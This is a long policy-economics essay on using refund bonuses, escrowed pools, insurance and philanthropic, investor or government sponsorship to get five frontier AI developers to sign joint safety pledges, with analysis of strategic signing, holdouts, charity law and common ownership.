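Large bonus pools are hard to secure with these bonds because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Brad Adderley, managing partner of the law firm Appleby, says in Appleby's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that catastrophe-bond investors and similar funds could not carry the whole risk of the data centres now under construction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, attributes the bonds' higher cost relative to traditional reinsurance, which is insurance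 for insurers, to this upfront funding. A reinsurer can promise more than it holds because hurricanes, earthquakes and failed pledges are unlikely to happen all at once. A sponsor with only one pledge cannot spread its risk in this way. If it held $3bn against possible claims of $4bn, it would run short if four firms signed.

Tabarrok expects the sponsor to pay for the same reason that lotteries pay out prizes after selling the tickets. A developer that doubted this would discount the bonus. If signing costs $0.5bn, a firm that expects failure needs to be at least 83 per cent sure of receiving a $0.6bn bonus, but only 50 per cent sure of receiving a $1bn one. The sponsor could therefore compensate for distrust by promising more, but securing the smaller bonus would usually be cheaper, since $2.4bn in escrow would cover four signers in full.

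Another participant in the Foresight Institute discussion suggested that for very large sums, a commitment of funds matters almost more than money in the bank. This might be true of a sponsor with a long record of paying its debts. A developer would have less reason to rely on a wealthy individual, whose fortune or opinions could change before the deadline. It would want the money held beyond the reach of the sponsor and its creditors, and the sponsor to have no right to cancel after the first firm had signed.

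### Pricing a failure that has never happened

Insurers usually set premiums from past losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI risks, and there is no data on refund bonuses for AI developers. The closest thing to a loss record comes from laboratory experiments, in which Tabarrok told the Foresight Institute that bonuses fell due about a third of the time. This is close to the 30 per cent assumed above, but the experiments involved students raising money for a project, so they are weak evidence of whether five companies will sign a pledge.

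Even where good models exist, the price of risk can change quickly. Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* reports that investors in catastrophe bonds were receiving about 5.2 per cent a year above the Treasury rate in early 2026. The premium was similar before Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, and was about 11 per cent in early 2023. Investors long avoided wildfire risk because they considered it too hard to model, and only became more willing to take it on in 2025. In Appleby's *Q1’26 Suggests Cat Bond Issuance Could Reach $20bn Again* (2026), Adderley recalls that the first bond for cyber risk also took a long time to appear. The sponsor of the first safety pledge should probably not count on the catastrophe-bond market.

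An insurer could instead ask experts to estimate the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify AI developers against catastrophes and charge each a fee based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which people give their own view and predict what others will answer.

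The same method could estimate how likely each developer is to sign, but the developers would be poor respondents because they stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the pledge, far more than any survey reward for honesty. An insurer would do better to survey former executives, lawyers and investors who know the companies but have no stake in the bonus. With only five firms to examine, it could also ask each one for evidence, such as draft board resolutions.

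According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, some people hope that catastrophe bonds would reveal what investors privately know about extreme AI risks. The premium on a pledge bond would likewise give the public, including the developers, a forecast of whether the pledge would succeed. A low premium might reassure developers that their rivals intended to sign, while a high one might discourage them and so cause the pledge to fail.

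Investors would also worry about trading with someone better informed. No one controls where a hurricane lands, but any of the five developers can make a unanimous pledge fail, so a person who knew how one company's board would vote could profit at other investors' expense. The sponsor would have to pay investors extra for that risk or sell the bond privately before the companies began to deliberate.

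### Signing in the hope of failure

A commenter in the online discussion *Why aren't assurance contracts widely used* describes how opponents of a project could exploit a refund bonus. Suppose people promise to vote for Michelle Obama if 100 million others do the same, and each signer gets a $1 gift card if too few sign. Her opponents could all sign, take the money from her supporters, and vote for someone else.

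A developer could do something similar. Suppose it would lose $5bn if a unanimous pledge took effect and would spend $0.5bn on signing. With a $1bn bonus, it would still sign if it thought the other four had less than a one in 12 chance of all signing. If several such firms signed because each expected another to refuse, they could bring into effect a pledge none wanted. Tabarrok, asked about this after his Foresight Institute talk, said it could create "force riders", people who have to pay for a good they did not want because others signed for the bonus. Developers in that position would have a strong reason to look for loopholes.

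In the two-fund design of Damle and colleagues, opponents might likewise contribute to the wrong fund to get a bonus. The paper proves that nobody would do so in its model, but the proof assumes that everyone thinks the project is equally likely to succeed or fail, which is not true of a developer confident that it will fail.

A smaller bonus is a better defence. If the bonus were $0.6bn instead of $1bn, the same firm would sign only if it thought the chance of all the others signing was below one in 56. But a bonus so close to the signing cost leaves little margin for firms whose costs are higher than the sponsor thinks. The sponsor could also make signing harder to fake, for example by requiring each firm to prepare its evaluators' contracts before it signs. That would deter some bonus hunters, but it would raise the signing cost for sincere firms too, so the bonus would have to rise.

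Cason and colleagues argue that paying bonuses only to early contributors greatly reduces the most a sponsor could owe, but this does not fully carry over to a pledge. In their experiment, people could contribute a little at a time, and only part of the money arrived early enough to earn a bonus. A developer signs only once, so if four firms signed before the early deadline and the fifth refused, the sponsor would still owe $4bn. An early deadline also would not deter a firm that is sure the pledge will fail, since that firm would happily sign on the first day.

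Limiting the bonus to the first two signers would cut the pool to $2bn, but Cason and colleagues note that when only the first few contributors can earn a bonus, the rest may stop contributing once they no longer qualify. The last three developers would each have to spend $0.5bn on signing, with no protection if one of the others refused. For them, the deal would be an ordinary assurance contract, which works only if they trust one another.

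### Arranged failures and holdouts

A $1bn bonus is well below the $2.5bn limit at which side deals to defeat a unanimous pledge become profitable, but the $45.5bn bonus is far above the equivalent limit for a four-of-five pledge. Suppose four firms are about to sign and each will gain $2bn if the pledge succeeds. If one withdraws, the other three each collect $43.5bn more than that, or $130.5bn more in total, and could easily cover the withdrawing firm's $2bn loss. The firm outside the pledge would lose only $17bn, so it could not outbid them. A bonus large enough to overcome free riding can therefore give the signers a much stronger reason to break the pledge.

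Requiring every firm to sign is the most effective response, because a small bonus is then enough and each signer still prefers the agreement to succeed. However, it also gives every firm a veto.

The contract could also ban developers from paying others to refuse to sign, and cancel the bonus of any that did. Such payments would be hard to find among developers that already do business with one another. A change of about 3 per cent in the price that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing could hide a $1bn payment within a year. Google, as a part-owner of Anthropic, would benefit indirectly if it refused to sign and Anthropic collected a bonus. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, its share of a $1bn bonus would be $0.1bn, enough to matter only in a close decision. The sponsor would need time to investigate these links before paying. But each added reason to withhold a bonus would make it less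 dependable for developers.

A holdout can make demands even when no one wants the pledge to fail. Suppose four firms have publicly signed a unanimous pledge that would earn each of them $2bn. Without a bonus, they would lose $8bn between them if the fifth refused, so it could demand up to that amount for its signature. A bonus of $1bn for each signer reduces their loss to $4bn. But the sponsor would have to pay those bonuses if the pledge failed, so the holdout can also demand a share of the $4bn the sponsor would save, and half of its bargaining power is now over the sponsor instead of the other firms.

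To prevent this, the sponsor could collect the signatures in sealed envelopes and have a trustee open them together at the deadline, so that no firm could be sure it was the last one needed. The sponsor would also have to give up its right to change the terms or make separate payments, so that a holdout had nobody to bargain with. But firms would lose any reassurance they get from seeing others sign, and the sponsor could not rescue a pledge that needed only one small concession to succeed.

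### Deciding whether the threshold was met

When a pledge comes close to its threshold, the sponsor and the signers may disagree about whether it succeeded. The sponsor saves $4bn if the fifth signature counts, while a firm that regrets signing can escape the pledge and collect $1bn if that signature is invalid. They could dispute whether a signature from xAI binds its parent company, whether a chief executive needed the board's approval, or whether a private letter changed a firm's obligations. A court might also block the pledge after all five had signed.

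These questions are easier than those facing insurers of AI accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover disasters caused by AI. A reader replied that the payment conditions would probably be the hard part, because someone would have to define which damage was attributable to AI. A bonus pool needs only a count of valid signatures on a given date to determine whether it must pay.

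An independent judge could do the counting. Before anyone signed, the sponsor and the developers would choose the judge and agree on one standard form, with no private amendments. After the deadline, the judge would have perhaps 30 days to certify the result, and the certificate could release money from escrow or under a letter of credit. It should also trigger any insurance or bond, so that the sponsor does not owe bonuses that its insurer refuses to cover. The judge's fees would be small beside a $4bn pool, but a firm that signed would have to wait about a month to learn whether it was bound. The contract would also need to state what happens if a court later cancels the pledge.

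The judge should certify only whether enough firms signed, and leave later breaches to a separate procedure. If a breach could also trigger the bonuses, one signer could break the pledge so that the others got paid, then ask them for a share. The sponsor would also have to keep the pool intact for the life of the pledge, adding as much as a year of holding costs. But with this separation, the bonus cannot protect a firm from rivals that sign and then cheat, so the pledge would need its own penalties for breaches.

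### Keeping the bonuses out of the race

If the pledge fails, the sponsor pays several developers just as they lose the prospect of joint restraint. A $1bn bonus would cover about ten days of Anthropic's computing from SpaceX at the full monthly rate, and a $45.5bn bonus nearly 15 months. The firm that refused would get nothing, which might be a benefit if the signers were the more careful developers. But some could have signed just to collect the bonus, and all of them would be free to train faster.

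The sponsor could require firms to spend their bonuses on security, outside evaluation or safety research. But a developer that already planned to spend $1bn on safety could pay for that work with the bonus and spend the $1bn it saved on chips. To prevent this, the contract would have to require spending above an agreed baseline, and an auditor would have to decide what counted as safety research.

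These conditions also make the bonus worth less to the firm. If a developer values each restricted dollar at 50 cents, it needs a bonus of $1bn instead of $0.5bn to cover the same signing cost, and the pool for a unanimous pledge must hold $4bn instead of $2bn. The discount would probably be smallest for firms that wanted to spend more on safety anyway, so the restriction might discourage bonus hunters more than sincere signers.

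Paying in instalments over several years would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to judge how a firm spent the money. A developer could still borrow against the later payments, but it would have less money available at any one time. The sponsor would have to keep the unpaid money in escrow, and firms would ask for a larger bonus to make up for the wait.

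## Could philanthropists or investors pay?

A private sponsor would need enough money to cover the worst case and a reason to risk it. If all five developers must sign and each would gain from the pledge, the bonus should in theory be just above the cost of signing. At most four firms can claim it, because the pledge succeeds if all five sign. The table sets the bonus 20% above the signing costs estimated earlier. Its last row shows what a sponsor would pay if the pledge succeeded but the firms saw no value in it and wanted their whole joint cost covered.

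| Amount ($bn) | Access pledge | Release pledge | Pacing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund bonus per signer | 0.01–0.12 | 0.06–0.6 | 0.12–1.2 |
| Bonus pool for a unanimous pledge | 0.05–0.5 | 0.2–2.4 | 0.5–4.8 |
| Average cost to the sponsor | 0.01–0.1 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.1–1.1 |
| Payments on success that cover every joint cost | 0.06–1.6 | 1–11 | 13–86 |

The average cost assumes, as before, that the pledge fails 30 per cent of the time and leaves three signers to pay.

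### What philanthropists give

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expected to pass $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone.

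The other specialist funders are much smaller. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and best guesses, estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct about $350m to AI safety in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation $250m, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic $100m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, is next with $30m. All the bulletin's estimates for 2026 total about $1.8bn, with some double counting.

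These funders could therefore afford the access pledge. Its largest pool, $0.5bn, is a little over a quarter of their combined giving for the year. The largest release pool would take more than a year of their giving, and the largest pacing pool would take more than two and a half years. But the pool is a deposit, which the sponsor gets back if everyone signs, so a funder's assets matter more than its annual budget.

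General foundations have larger assets but different purposes. The Gates Foundation planned to spend about $9bn in 2026. Half of that would cover the largest pacing pool, but the foundation would have to divert the money from vaccines and anti-poverty work. The Lilly Endowment gives mainly to education, religion and community development, much of it in Indiana. Either could decide to fund work on AI, but a foundation new to the subject is unlikely to be the first to sponsor an untested contract with five technology companies.

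### Fortunes made of developers' shares

The money that could fund even the largest unanimous pool comes from the developers themselves. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing, which shows that at the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2bn of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8bn of shares. A year earlier it had about $14m on hand.

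| Source of money | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn at the end of 2025 | Nearly all OpenAI shares or rights to them |
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn at the offer price | A promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80bn at $95 a share | Anthropic shares |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's matching gifts | About $76bn | Pledges of Anthropic shares |

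Only a small part of this is ready to spend. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41m in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation planned to invest at least $1bn in 2026, and that its priorities included making society more resilient to AI. It appears to have kept to that plan. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1bn of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

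Anthropic's founders could also go back on their pledge. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledge is voluntary and can be revoked, and that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The seven founders each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing, according to Financial Express. At $83 a share, that would have brought them just under $2bn in total before tax, which would cover any access pool and most release pools. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". It also reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

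The staff pledges also depend on the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates of $23bn from employees and $53bn from the company, which donates up to three shares for each one a long-serving employee gives.

Shares are a risky way to secure a bonus because their price can drop before the deadline. If a sponsor had set aside $4.8bn of Anthropic stock at the opening price on its first day of trading, the stock would have been worth about $4.2bn by the close. A developer would want either cash in escrow or stock worth considerably more than the bonus.

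A pledge might itself lower the share price, but this is less of a problem for a refund bonus. The sponsor owes the bonus only if the pledge fails, and in that case the restraint would not reduce the shares' value. A sponsor who promised to compensate firms for complying would have to pay just as the shares lost value.

However, a sponsor who held developers' shares could lose a lot of money if a pacing pledge succeeded. At the top of the earlier range, the pledge would cost Anthropic $35bn and OpenAI $29bn, or about 2.3 per cent of each company's value. The founders' pledged shares would then lose about $2.6bn, Anthropic's fund $1.9bn and the OpenAI Foundation $3.9bn. Each of these losses exceeds the $1.1bn average cost of the bonuses, so such a sponsor might not want the pledge to succeed.

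A donor who fears a disaster might accept the loss. But a donor might also argue that faster growth at Anthropic pays for more safety research, since each 1 per cent rise in the share price adds about $2.7bn to the combined value of the fund and the pledges. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a rule that strengthens this argument. The fund starts with 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline.

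The established safety funders have similar links. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose foundation also funds AI safety research, have invested in Anthropic as well, according to Asianet Newsable. Charitable money is even flowing into the developers. Financial Express reports that a donor-advised fund set up by Reed Hastings, a director of Anthropic, expressed interest in buying up to $300m of its shares. (Donors to such a fund take their tax deduction at once and recommend grants later.)

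None of this disqualifies these donors, who may understand the risks better than most. But Google or Meta could reasonably ask whether a sponsor with Anthropic shares had designed the terms to suit Anthropic.

### A developer as sponsor

Anthropic's fund could sponsor a pledge directly. It would need to cover bonuses only for the other four firms, because a bonus paid to Anthropic would just move money within the company. At $1.2bn per firm, the fund would owe up to $3.6bn if Anthropic signed and another firm refused, and up to $4.8bn if Anthropic itself refused. It could afford either, since $4.8bn is 6 per cent of its value.

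The offer would give Anthropic a reason to sign. It would also signal that Anthropic expected success, as inventors did in the experiment on refund bonuses and quality. But if the pledge failed, Anthropic would have to pay the competitors it wanted to slow down, and its stockholders might object. The company says it may use the fund for large donations to nonprofits or payments to groups of people, and it has not mentioned payments to rivals.

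The OpenAI Foundation would be an even stranger sponsor. It controls OpenAI, so it could try to make the company sign without paying it. Offering bonuses to the other four firms might help, but they would want to know why the foundation had not first used its power over OpenAI.

### Charity law and payments to companies

US law lets a charity pay a company, but restricts what the payment can be for. A charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must serve the public, and any benefit to private parties must be incidental. To judge this, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks whether the private benefit is an unavoidable by-product of the public one and small in comparison.

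Two older decisions show when a charity's work may benefit private parties. In 1970 the IRS granted charitable status to a group that preserved a lake for public recreation. The work also benefited the owners of lakefront houses, but nobody could have improved the lake without benefiting them. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the US Tax Court upheld the denial of tax exemption to a school for political campaign workers, because nearly all its graduates went on to work for Republicans.

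A refund bonus falls somewhere between the two. It is meant to make AI safer for everyone, as the lake group's work was meant to keep the water clean, but the developers receive cash rather than benefiting as a side effect. A $0.12bn bonus for a firm that spent $0.1bn on signing looks much like a reimbursement, but the $45.5bn that the uncertain firm needed in the four-of-five example would be very hard to call an incidental benefit.

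A refund bonus is also awkward for a charity because it falls due when the public has received nothing. Charities have paid companies on conditional terms before, as in 2009, when the Gates Foundation and several governments promised drug companies a subsidy for pneumococcal vaccines, but that money bought vaccines that children received. The sponsor of a refund bonus would have to argue that the offer itself served the public by making agreement more likely, just as a guarantee can be useful even when the guarantor ends up paying. That argument is reasonable, but a prudent charity would ask the IRS for a ruling before making the offer.

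A private foundation that makes a grant to a company must also check that the company spends the money on the charitable purpose, and report this to the IRS. A bonus that a developer could spend on chips would not meet this rule unless the IRS accepted it as a fee for signing. Restricting the money to safety work would make it easier to comply, but the bonus would have to be larger.

A private foundation is also not allowed to pay certain insiders, including its large donors and any company in which its insiders hold more than 35 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's founders jointly control most of its votes. If they endowed a single private foundation, Anthropic might count as an insider, in which case the foundation could offer bonuses only to Anthropic's rivals.

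Donors can avoid most of these limits by giving up the tax benefits. Anthropic made its fund a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form, partly for this flexibility. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the law makes a nonprofit foundation spend some of its assets every year and publish its tax filings, while an LLC has to do neither. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told the newspaper that, in exchange, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". A billionaire could also pay a bonus from taxed income, which might be the simplest way to fund a pool of a few hundred million dollars.

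### What else the money could buy

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160m to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68m over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four. The largest release pool would pay for fifteen grants the size of Resolution's.

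That comparison overstates the cost of the bonus, since the sponsor would usually get the pool back. A better one uses the average cost of each additional success. If the bonus raised the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent, each extra access pledge would cost at most about $0.4bn, the price of two or three Resolutions. Each extra pacing pledge would cost at most about $3.6bn, twice what all AI safety funders together expected to give in 2026, though a year of slower training at all five developers could well be worth more than that to someone who takes the danger seriously.

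Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. This favours a bonus pool, which needs a good contract, a judge and a bank account, but very few researchers. But Coefficient Giving also believes that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, which counts against tying up billions while five boards deliberate.

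For the access pledge, a donor could also pay for the evaluators. By the earlier estimate, teams at all five firms would cost $0.1bn to $0.25bn a year. The donor would spend this money even if every firm cooperated. But the spending would reduce the joint cost, fund work that charities already support, and be useful even if only three firms took part. It would not address the concerns that probably matter more to a developer, such as the risk to its trade secrets.

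These choices will become easier if the expected donations arrive. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading US AI firms could add at least $37bn a year in intended philanthropy. One-eighth of that would fill the largest pacing pool. UA.News reports that employees and institutions told TechCrunch much of the Anthropic money would probably go to groups linked to AI safety and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

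### Investors who own several developers

An investor with shares in all five developers does not care which of them wins customers from the others, so it might be a more natural sponsor than a philanthropist. The table shows the main overlapping stakes held by technology companies and one sovereign fund. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) estimated the OpenAI figures and the small Anthropic stakes in March, before Anthropic's listing. The larger Anthropic stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

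| Owner | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic | Other interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6%, if it invests all it promised | 14.7%, without votes | Sells cloud computing to Anthropic |
| Google | None listed | 13.7%, without votes | Competes with both and sells cloud computing to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 23% | 1.3% | Sells cloud computing |
| Nvidia | 4% | 2.6% | Sells the chips used in training |
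| MGX, of Abu Dhabi | Undisclosed | In talks to invest in February 2026 | Also owns part of xAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic also share financial investors. NDTV's *OpenAI And Anthropic Vying For Funding, But Whose Side Are Investors On?* cites a Wired analysis that found about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers had invested in both companies, making up almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors. Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026) names Sequoia Capital, Altimeter Capital and JPMorgan's growth fund among the firms that have invested in both or are about to. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have backed OpenAI but not Anthropic.

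Index funds, which buy every company in a stock index, have the broadest holdings. They can own Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and will be able to add OpenAI if it lists in 2027. Suppose a manager's index funds held 8 per cent of each developer, and one firm stayed out of a pledge and took $5bn of profit from the other four. The outsider's gain is what makes a four-of-five pledge so expensive, but the funds would be no better off, because they would gain $0.4bn on that firm and lose $0.4bn on the rest.

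Their reward for sponsoring a unanimous pledge is modest, however. Suppose success is worth $2bn to each firm, a $0.6bn bonus raises the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent, and signing costs are negligible. The offer would then bring the five firms a combined expected gain of $3bn and cost the sponsor $0.54bn on average. The owner with 8 per cent of each firm would receive $0.24bn of that gain and recover 8 per cent of any bonuses through its shares in the signers, but it would still lose about $0.26bn on average. An owner would need a little over 15 per cent of each firm to break even. Several index managers could reach that share together, but each would prefer the others to pay, which is the same free-rider problem the bonus was meant to solve.

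An index fund also holds shares in companies across the rest of the economy. If a pledge cut the probability of a 10 per cent market crash by one percentage point, it would be worth $10bn to clients with $10tn invested, enough to justify any of the unanimous pools. But the gain would go to the clients, and a manager charging 0.05 per cent a year would earn only another $5m a year from it. The manager could hardly pay the bonus from its own profits, and a fund that promised to follow an index would struggle to justify sending a billion dollars of its clients' money to Google.

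The companies with the largest stakes have mixed motives. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a pacing pledge might cost them more in sales than they gained as shareholders. The access and release pledges would hardly affect those sales. But the stakes are small compared with the companies' own market values. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5 per cent of Amazon's market value before the listing, so even a 2.3 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would take little more than 0.1 per cent off Amazon's.

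### Do shared owners soften competition?

Economists disagree about whether common ownership changes how companies behave. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) examines US airlines, many of which had the same large fund managers as shareholders. It estimates that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners. Part of the evidence comes from a merger of two fund managers, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel.

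Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the same industry in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The earlier work measured common ownership by combining shareholdings with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. They found that the market shares, not the shareholdings, produced the link with fares. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested the idea on breakfast cereal and found that a model in which each company maximises its own profit fitted prices better than one in which it also counts its rivals' profits.

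Part of the difficulty is that common owners have no obvious way to soften competition, since a fund manager rarely tells an airline what to charge. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) suggests that common owners don't push for pay that depends strongly on performance, which gives managers less reason to compete hard. This effect would probably be weak for the founders who run most of the AI developers, because they already have most of their wealth in one company.

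Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, believes that cross-holdings have already dampened competition in AI and wants regulators to unwind them. He cites a January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission on how cloud companies' investments bind AI developers to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic share dozens of investors and still cut their prices in 2026 and complained publicly of pressure to race, which suggests that cross-holdings have not dampened competition much. Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, has said that startups "win or lose on the field", which suggests that he invests in several so that he will own part of whichever one wins.

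Sharma also notes that companies such as Amazon count increases in the value of their AI stakes as profit. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8bn to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A pledge that lowered Anthropic's valuation would reduce Amazon's reported profit in the same quarter, while any benefit from a safer industry would take years to show.

If common owners do soften competition, investors can produce restraint, but competition authorities would also have a reason to watch them. An investor who paid rivals to hold back together would attract attention, particularly after an antitrust suit in September 2026 accused four developers of agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

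### Voting and conditional capital

A shareholder who wants a company to sign a pledge would normally vote for it, which costs almost nothing. At these five companies, outside shareholders would probably lose the vote. The founders and a trust control Anthropic, where Amazon and Google have no votes, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Elon Musk at SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet all have shares with extra votes. Selling shares in protest would only pass them to someone who cared less about the pledge.

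A bonus appeals to an investor mainly because it does not require votes. An investor can offer one to a founder who would ignore a shareholder resolution. But all the other shareholders would benefit without paying for it.

Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. Amazon agreed to invest $15bn in OpenAI upfront and another $35bn if OpenAI met certain conditions, according to Siegler, who thinks one of them may be a stock-market listing. An investor could also require OpenAI to join a unanimous pledge. With $35bn at stake, that condition would influence OpenAI far more than a bonus of $0.6bn or $1.2bn, and it would cost the investor nothing unless OpenAI refused and the investor missed a good investment.

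An investor's threat to withhold money works best on a company that has few other sources of capital. OpenAI's losses may soon force it to raise more, but investors have little to withhold from Google and Meta, which have advertising revenue. Competition among investors also weakens the threat, because a fund that attached awkward conditions could lose its place in the round to one that didn't. Even firms that used to avoid backing competing companies have found these investments hard to turn down.

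An investor who funded the bonuses would also learn things that the developers want to keep from each other. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told the Los Angeles Times that the real danger of shared investors is "information leakage". A fund that negotiated with all five boards would know which were reluctant, and could trade on that knowledge.

### A precedent in the bond market

Sustainability-linked bonds let investors put a price on a company's promise. The company borrows money and sets itself a target, such as lower carbon emissions by a certain year. If it misses the target, it pays a higher interest rate. The Italian energy company Enel sold the first bond of this type in 2019, and many later issuers copied its penalty of a quarter of a percentage point, or $2.5m a year on a $1bn bond.

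Enel's own bonds were an early test. Enel had promised to cut its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023, but it emitted 160 grams, after an energy crisis in which Italy burned more coal to save gas. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point. Even on €10bn of bonds, that would add €25m a year, less than 0.03 per cent of the company's 2023 revenue. A penalty that small was unlikely to outweigh a national emergency, and it might not have outweighed a much smaller inconvenience.

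*Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared early sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary bonds. Investors accepted lower interest rates on the sustainability-linked bonds, and the average issuer saved more than it would have to pay for missing its target, so it could save money without changing anything. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022), a World Bank paper, found further weaknesses in these bonds. Some issuers set the target date close to the repayment date, so that a penalty would apply only briefly, or kept the right to repay the bond early.

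Most of this evidence is about how companies design and price the bonds. It is much harder to tell whether the bonds change what companies do, because a company that already expects to cut its emissions has the most reason to issue one. But the small penalties and the loopholes suggest that issuers did not expect the bonds to impose a serious burden on them.

A quarter-point penalty on $50bn of debt would cost an AI developer $125m a year, less than Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter. The penalty would have to be 15 percentage points to match $7.5bn, the lowest estimate of what a pacing pledge would cost Anthropic. No company would sell such a bond if it could borrow elsewhere on ordinary terms.

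The same quarter-point cut in interest looks more useful for covering the cost of signing a release pledge. Over four years it would save a developer $0.5bn, the top estimate of what signing would cost a firm. Lenders could promise the cut to a developer if it signed a pledge that required every firm's signature and another firm refused. This would be a refund bonus paid in instalments, and it would not need a separate pool of money because the lenders would collect less interest. It would suit developers that borrow heavily, but lenders would need to value the chance of a pledge enough to accept a lower return if it failed.

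## Could governments pay?

A large government could easily afford the bonuses for a unanimous pledge. The biggest pool in the earlier estimates, $4.8bn for the pacing pledge, is about an eighth of the $39bn that the US Congress set aside in 2022 for new semiconductor factories. The $136.5bn pool from the four-of-five example would be much harder to justify, since it is more than twice as large as the whole semiconductor programme. The table shows three large promises that governments made to private companies.

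| Programme | Money committed | What triggered payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal advance market commitment, 2009 | $1.5bn from five governments and the Gates Foundation | Delivery of vaccine doses that poor countries had ordered | Three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children by 2020 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | About $18bn from the US government | Development work under some contracts, delivery of authorised doses under others | Two authorised covid vaccines within seven months |
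| CHIPS Act, 2022 | $52.7bn from the US government, including the $39bn for factories | Construction and production milestones | New factories in Arizona and elsewhere, some of them years late |

The donors behind the pneumococcal programme guaranteed about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the supply. In return, each manufacturer agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 a dose under a ten-year contract. Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimate in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the programme's vaccines saved 700,000 lives. The first two vaccines were already far along in development, so the money probably did more to expand supply than to encourage invention.

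Unlike these donors, who paid for success, the sponsor of a refund bonus pays if the pledge fails. Warp Speed is a partial precedent. The US government promised up to $1.2bn to AstraZeneca and up to $2.1bn to Sanofi and GSK for covid vaccines that US regulators never authorised. Officials could defend those contracts because they had bet on several vaccines and others worked, but the sponsor of a single pledge would have no other success to point to.

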